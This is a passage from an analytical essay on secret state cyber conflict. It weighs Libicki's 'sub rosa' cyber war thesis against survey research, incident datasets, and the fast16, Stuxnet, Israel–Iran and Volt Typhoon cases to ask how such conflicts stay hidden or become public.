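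A secret attack can therefore calm one situation and inflame another. A government that discovers corrupted logistics data in a quiet year may treat it as a nuisance, but during a standoff it may fear that an invasion is hours away. In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) describe a related danger. If the United States or China finds the other's intruders in its networks during a crisis, it may mistake spying for attack preparations and respond with force. This could happen even if neither had attacked and both had kept everything secret until then.

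Records of past cyber operations are inconclusive about escalation. Valeriano and Jensen, writing for the Cato Institute, found that states mostly showed restraint between 2000 and 2016. But the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American defence research organisation, calls the claim that cyber operations calm crises an extrapolation, because the studies behind it were not designed to test what such operations do in a militarised crisis.

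### Whether the public would demand revenge

Libicki's mechanism depends on people pressing for revenge if they know about an attack. Survey experiments can test this by giving respondents different versions of an imaginary attack and asking how the government should respond.

Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, varied the means of an attack, its effects, and the timing and certainty of attribution. They argue that people respond more to covertness (how sure the government is of the attacker's identity and how long it takes to establish it) than to the type of attack or the amount of damage. Some scholars argue instead that the type of attack matters most, and that people are less inclined to retaliate against hackers than against bombers. Others argue that the amount of damage matters most.

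*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) reports an experiment in which 2,025 Americans chose between pairs of scenarios. In a typical pair, described in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), intelligence agencies were 70 percent certain that China was responsible for one attack and 40 percent certain that Britain was responsible for another. The scenarios also varied the type of retaliation and the risk of escalation. Respondents supported retaliation less when the agencies were less certain, but the effect depended on the suspected country and the respondent's party. If a secret exchange leaks with only weak evidence about who started it, the public may therefore press less hard for revenge than Libicki feared, at least when the suspect is a friendly state.

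Denying a covert action may help limit escalation even when few people believe the denial. *Denying the Obvious* found, in survey experiments on actions that are covert in name only, that denials significantly reduced the target public's support for escalation. But in an earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon, American respondents supported an airstrike or war against Russia about equally whether Russia admitted or denied causing an explosion at a NATO base. If denials do work, two governments could keep some of the benefit of secrecy even after their conflict became obvious.

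In a later article, Sukin and Hedgecock argue that deniable attacks make retaliation more likely but less intense. That would fit a long series of small attacks better than Libicki's single exchange followed by silence.

The public may also be less vengeful than his argument requires. After the SolarWinds hack, a large intrusion into American government and company networks that became public in December 2020, politicians of both parties called for retaliation. *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, published in The National Interest, reported survey results showing that the public was highly sceptical of retaliating, although Americans readily support retaliation for physical attacks. SolarWinds was mainly espionage, and a destructive attack might have angered people more. If voters care little about an attack, hiding it from them removes little pressure to retaliate.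 Secrecy would then matter most for attacks severe enough to anger the public, which are also the hardest to hide.

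## Whether cyber conflicts stay hidden

Secrecy can make it easier for governments to back down only if both sides keep the secret. The public record is a poor test of whether they do, because it includes only the conflicts that came to light. Those cases show how secrets come out and how long they last, but not what share of secrets come out.

### What a count of operations leaves out

Valeriano and Jensen, in their paper for the Cato Institute, base their finding of restraint on 272 documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Each operation is a campaign that may include thousands of incidents. Just under 15 percent were "degradations", meant to damage or destroy part of the target's networks or functions. The rest were espionage and limited disruption, such as defacing websites. The victim retaliated in cyberspace within a year in 89 cases, about a third, and 54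 of those responses were low in severity. Only 11 operations seem to have won even a temporary political concession, and all 11 also involved other kinds of pressure, such as sanctions or military threats.

Valeriano and Jensen accept that, beyond the cases they count, there are "surely countless others" that nobody knows about. A sub rosa cyber war could be missing from their count. If only the first attack became public, the figures could still mislead. A victim that retaliated in secret would appear to have done nothing, so some of the restraint in the data may be hidden retaliation. A government that gave way but told its public it had another reason would appear to have conceded nothing.

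The count is also likely to miss some kinds of attack more than others. Suppose, hypothetically, that states carry out 100 attacks that disrupt systems and 100 that corrupt data, and that 80 percent of the disruptions become public but only 10 percent of the corruptions do. Researchers would find 80 disruptions and 10 corruptions, and conclude that corruption accounts for 11 percent of attacks when the true figure is 50 percent.

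Larger datasets have the same problem. The Modern War Institute describes a later version of the same dataset that runs to 2020. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents V.1.2* (2024) lists 2,889 incidents from January 2000 to May 2024, but it also draws on public information.

In *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*, Buchanan (2017) replied to research that had found little backlash against American cyber operations. He warned that incomplete numbers are misleading, because it is hard to tell what is a response to what when much of the activity is hidden. For example, a group often linked to Russia published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The group may have been responding to a secret American operation, which may itself have been a response to Russian hacking, but anyone who saw only the leak would take it for the first move.

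### Sabotage that took years to find

The same leak led researchers to sabotage that had stayed hidden for about two decades. One of the stolen tools, published in 2017, contained a reference to fast16. That October someone uploaded a copy of the fast16 program to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files. Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* recounts that no one noticed it until 2019, when Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne found it but could not work out what it did. He and a colleague, Vitaly Kamluk, eventually used AI to decipher it and published their findings in April 2026. A timestamp dates the code to August 2005.

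The program was designed to corrupt calculations and to spread so that every computer in a facility would make the same errors, according to The Hacker News (2026). Symantec's *Fast16*, an analysis by another security company, established that the calculations were explosion simulations of the kind used to design nuclear weapons. Engineers who saw the false results might have concluded that a sound design had failed. The physicist David Albright told Zetter Zero Day that the evidence pointed to Iran as the target, though he could not exclude North Korea or Syria. The NSA leak suggests that the United States or an ally wrote the program.

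Nobody knows whether the victims discovered the sabotage. Symantec noticed that the saboteurs added support for an older version of the simulation software after they had already supported a newer one. The engineers may have gone back to the older version when their results looked odd, which would mean they knew something was wrong but blamed the software.

Fast16 strongly supports Libicki's claim that corrupted data can pass for a technical fault. It also shows that the datasets can miss attacks, since it dates from the period Valeriano and Jensen studied, but nobody had publicly identified it as sabotage when they made their count. It is weaker evidence for a sub rosa war, which both sides keep hidden, because the victim may never have known about the attack.

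Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, was discovered much sooner. Zetter Zero Day attributes it to the United States and Israel and reports that a Dutch mole installed it in Iran in the autumn of 2007. It did its damage gradually while showing operators normal readings. It stayed hidden for three years, until it spread to computers outside the plant and made them crash.

Stuxnet was meant to slow Iran's nuclear programme and buy time for negotiations, which worked best if Iran did not know about the attack. In Libicki's hidden coercion, by contrast, the victim has to know who is hurting it and why. The worm went on disrupting Iranian engineers' work after it became public, because they had lost confidence in their computers and equipment.

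### Israel and Iran come into the open

Israel and Iran come closer to the two-sided conflict that Libicki described. Good Authority, a political science website, notes that they had long carried out covert cyber operations against each other without either government publicly taking credit. According to *Cyberwar Between Iran and Israel Out in the Open* (Baram, Ram and Ben Israel, 2021), the conflict became public in April 2020.

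On 24 April 2020, hackers tried to disrupt Israel's water and sewage systems but did no significant damage. On 9 May, the traffic-control computers at Shahid Rajaee, a busy Iranian port, crashed, which put the port out of action for days. Each government had good reason to suspect the other. Israel confirmed the attack on its water supply, and its cyber chief, Yigal Unna, warned publicly that it could have put too much chlorine in the water. But he did not comment on the port, according to The Media Line's *Israeli Cyber Chief Divulges Details of Failed Iran-attributed Attack on Water System*. Iran never claimed the water attack. It played down the damage to the port, and some Iranian outlets denied that there had been an attack, according to an analyst in The World's *Iran-Israel cyberattacks threaten unofficial rules of engagement* (2020).

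Unnamed officials soon told American newspapers that Israel was responsible for the port attack. Limor (2020), in *'Someone wanted everyone to know'*, argued that this publicity was deliberate and meant only to deter Iran. If he was right, Israel chose to give up secrecy but still declined to acknowledge the attack.

Publicity may also have prompted the retaliation. The Strategist's *Israel and Iran* cites a New York Times report that Israel's defence minister, Naftali Bennett, decided Israel needed to respond once the Israeli media had blamed Iran for the first attack. Libicki thought secrecy would prevent this kind of pressure, though the evidence for it here is second-hand and concerns only one minister.

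That summer, explosions and fires hit several Iranian military and nuclear sites. Baram and colleagues found that Iran blamed most of them on human error or technical mishaps. After a blast at the Natanz nuclear site on 2 July, Iranian officials said they had identified the attackers but preferred not to name them. Israel's new defence minister, Benny Gantz, would neither confirm nor deny an Israeli role. It is unclear how many of these incidents, if any, began with a cyberattack, so they are better evidence of how the two governments handle blame than of how they handle cyber conflict. Iran left itself free not to retaliate, as Libicki would expect, but it did so while publicly saying that it knew who was responsible.

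By 2025 attackers were announcing their own attacks. In June, during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran, a group called Predatory Sparrow claimed an attack on Iran's Bank Sepah. A day later it announced that it had drained about $90 million from Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange, according to the Lieber Institute's *Non-State Cyber Actors in the 12-Day War*. The group sent the money to addresses from which nobody could recover it. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that many people believe the group is linked to Israeli military intelligence, but that Israel does not officially acknowledge offensive cyber operations. When The Record published its report, neither the bank nor Iranian officials had commented on the attack.

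In June 2026 Yossi Karadi, the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, told a German newspaper that Iranian cyberattacks had risen from about 1,600 in June 2025 to 4,800 after the United States and Israel began an offensive against Iran in February 2026 (The News International, *Israel accuses Iran of ‘intensifying’ cyberattacks after US-Israeli offensive*, 2026). These are single incidents, so they are not comparable with Valeriano and Jensen's 272 operations.

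Baram and colleagues suggest that publicity may have led to the escalation of 2020, because each side wanted to show that it would retaliate. Israel's air campaign in 2025 was mainly directed at Iran's nuclear programme, a dispute much older than the port attack, so it would be a mistake to blame the later wars on the loss of secrecy in cyberspace. Once the two countries were openly bombing each other, they had much less reason to hide their hacking.

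### China's private message

China's intrusions into American infrastructure were publicly known, but China acknowledged its role in secret. The campaign, which security researchers named Volt Typhoon, reached computer networks at ports, water utilities, airports and other sites. Investigators attributed it to China as soon as they discovered it. Chinese officials usually blamed a criminal group, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*.

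In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had acknowledged the Volt Typhoon campaign at a secret meeting in Geneva the previous December, citing unnamed people familiar with the meeting. The remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous" (quoted in Schneier on Security, *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*), but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission. The Chinese side linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at SentinelOne, told the newspaper that an official would probably say such a thing, even in private, only on instructions from the top of the government (WLS-AM, 2025).

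If the account is accurate, it fits Libicki's view that a state can threaten another more effectively in private. The Americans already knew who was in their networks, but in Geneva they learned the motive. They concluded that China wanted to scare the United States away from a conflict over Taiwan, according to SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*. But the private message became public within about four months. News reports call Volt Typhoon a series of cyberattacks, but they describe hackers gaining access that could be used for disruption later, which in Libicki's terms is closer to a threat than to a war.

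The four cases compare as follows:

| Case | What the victim knew | Whether both sides stayed silent | Who broke the silence | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast16** | Perhaps only that its results looked wrong | Yes, but the victim may have had nothing to disclose | A leak in 2017, then security companies in 2026 | No known response |
| **Stuxnet** | That centrifuges were failing, but not why | Until 2010 | The worm itself, by spreading, and outside experts | Iranian engineers distrusted their own equipment |
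| **Israel and Iran, 2020** | That it had been attacked, and probably by whom | Each kept quiet about its own attack, but Israel disclosed the one it suffered | Israel, and unnamed officials speaking to newspapers | More attacks, and more publicity |
| **Volt Typhoon** | Who was in its networks, and later why | No, but China kept its admission private | Investigators, then people familiar with the Geneva meeting | More public accusations on both sides |

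None of these was strictly a sub rosa cyber war, in which both governments know about the conflict and hide it. The closest candidate is the conflict between Israel and Iran before April 2020, but less is known about it than about the others.

### Who breaks the silence now

In 2009, Libicki treated disclosure largely as a choice for the two governments, though he warned that third parties might know more than either government thought. Since then, outsiders have become much more able to disclose a conflict themselves. Security companies study malicious programs from many countries and publish what they find without needing either government's permission. Once a sample is in a shared collection such as VirusTotal, anyone can examine it again years later with better tools, as happened with fast16. An intelligence service may withhold evidence to avoid exposing its methods, but a company that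 found the program itself has less to protect.

Leaks are the second way hidden conflicts become public. The NSA had no say in the publication of its tools, and officials who talk to reporters may be serving their government's purposes or their own.

Governments also speak publicly about cyber operations more often. *Public Secrets* (2023), Gil Baram's study of operations between 1996 and 2019, found that attackers used public strategies in 20 percent of cases and defenders in 50 percent. Democracies tended to claim credit or name the attacker, while less democratic states tended to issue public denials. These figures cover only operations that became known, so they overstate how open governments are. If there were one wholly secret operation for every known one, defenders would have used public strategies in only 25 percent of cases.

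A victim's government still has reasons to say nothing. One that Lawfare's *Why Do Governments Reveal Cyber Intrusions?* adds to Libicki's list is that the government can watch and deceive an intruder who believes nobody has noticed. The government is then hiding its knowledge from the attacker as well as the public, so the two sides don't share a secret as they do in the conflicts Libicki described.

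A government can also disclose an intrusion without naming the state it suspects, as Singapore did after an intrusion into the health group SingHealth. Baram and Sommer (2019) think it did so partly to avoid damaging relations and escalating the situation. Singapore could not have stopped its public from asking who was responsible, but it avoided having to act against the suspected state.

Libicki's rule for the odds of exposure leaves out time. If an operation has the same chance, h, of being discovered each year, then:

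P(still hidden after t years) = (1 − h)^t

If h, the yearly chance of exposure, is 5 percent (an invented figure), an operation has a 95 percent chance of staying hidden for one year, about 86 percent for three years, and 34 percent for 21 years. In practice h will vary, and may fall as old computers go out of use or rise as investigators get better tools. Even so, a government that needs secrecy only until a crisis has passed is much more likely to keep its secret long enough than one that needs it kept forever.

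### Neither confirming nor denying

Brown and Fazal (2021), in *#SorryNotSorry*, argue instead that the most useful position lies between secrecy and admission. States accused of cyber operations often neither confirm nor deny them, and either refuse to comment or give an answer that only sounds like a denial. By remaining a suspect, a state can make its rivals think it is capable and determined while avoiding the risk of escalation that an open admission would bring.

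Gantz's answer about the Natanz blast fits this account well. He said that "not every incident" in Iran had to do with Israel, which left people free to believe that this one did. Predatory Sparrow's announcements go further, because they make the attack public and let people suspect Israel while the Israeli government says nothing.

Brown and Fazal agree with Libicki that governments can limit escalation by not admitting what they have done. But in Libicki's sub rosa war, outsiders should notice nothing and their suspicion is a danger, whereas Brown and Fazal see suspicion among other rivals as part of the benefit. Libicki's 2011 article on ambiguity is closer to their view than his 2009 work, because it allows for cases where responsibility is officially in doubt but nobody is fooled. Brown and Fazal's account applies less well to fast16 and Stuxnet, which operated while nobody was suspected.

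Manley (2022), in *Cyber in the Shadows*, expects cyber operations to become more covert because states will want to stay below the threshold of armed conflict. He thinks covertness is most necessary when a weaker state attacks a stronger one, because the weaker state can continue only as long as the stronger one chooses to tolerate the attacks. His examples include Stuxnet and Russia's interference in the 2016 American election. Both became widely known, so they are evidence that an attacker can avoid admitting an operation and escape open war, but not that it can keep the operation secret.

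### War or spying

Other scholars doubt that "war" is the right word for these conflicts. In *Policy Roundtable*, by Chesney, Smeets and colleagues, Joshua Rovner argues that cyber conflict is largely an intelligence contest, in which rival services try to gain information, protect their own and corrupt the other side's. Such a contest includes sabotage that makes an organisation slower and more quarrelsome, and preparations that might be useful in a future war. Fast16 fits the description of sabotage, and Volt Typhoon that of preparation for war.

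Rovner's account explains why secrecy is normal. He argues that war and arms races depend on showing an enemy what one can do, while success in an intelligence contest depends on keeping the other side unaware. His account also explains why hidden cyber conflicts may have no clear end. A war has to stop at some point, but intelligence services can keep competing for as long as their countries are rivals, even if their governments are unsure what they want from the contest. This supports Libicki's picture of conflicts that intelligence services run and nobody formally settles.

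It gives less support to Libicki's idea of hidden coercion. A coercer has to reveal enough for its victim to understand the demand. Rovner calls this adversarial diplomacy and separates it from the intelligence contest, though he admits the two are close. China's reported message in Geneva counts as adversarial diplomacy, even though it concerned intrusions that look like intelligence work.

The contributors to the roundtable were almost evenly split. Michael Warner, a historian at the NSA and US Cyber Command, argues that the scale of cyber operations has made them something different from intelligence. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett agree, and argue that the interconnection of networks pushes states into constant activity against each other. Nina Kollars objects to the focus on states. She calls their competition "a tiny parcel" of a larger one, in which private companies dominate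 the collection and analysis of data.

Chesney and Smeets, who introduced the roundtable, write that cyberspace lets states act secretly and on a very large scale, but that the more a state does, the less of it may stay secret. None of the contributors resolves this problem. The same problem arose in the example of ten attacks that were each fairly safe but together more likely than not to be exposed. It would favour narrow operations such as fast16, which its makers designed not to spread beyond the target's network, over the long exchange of attacks that the word "war" suggests.
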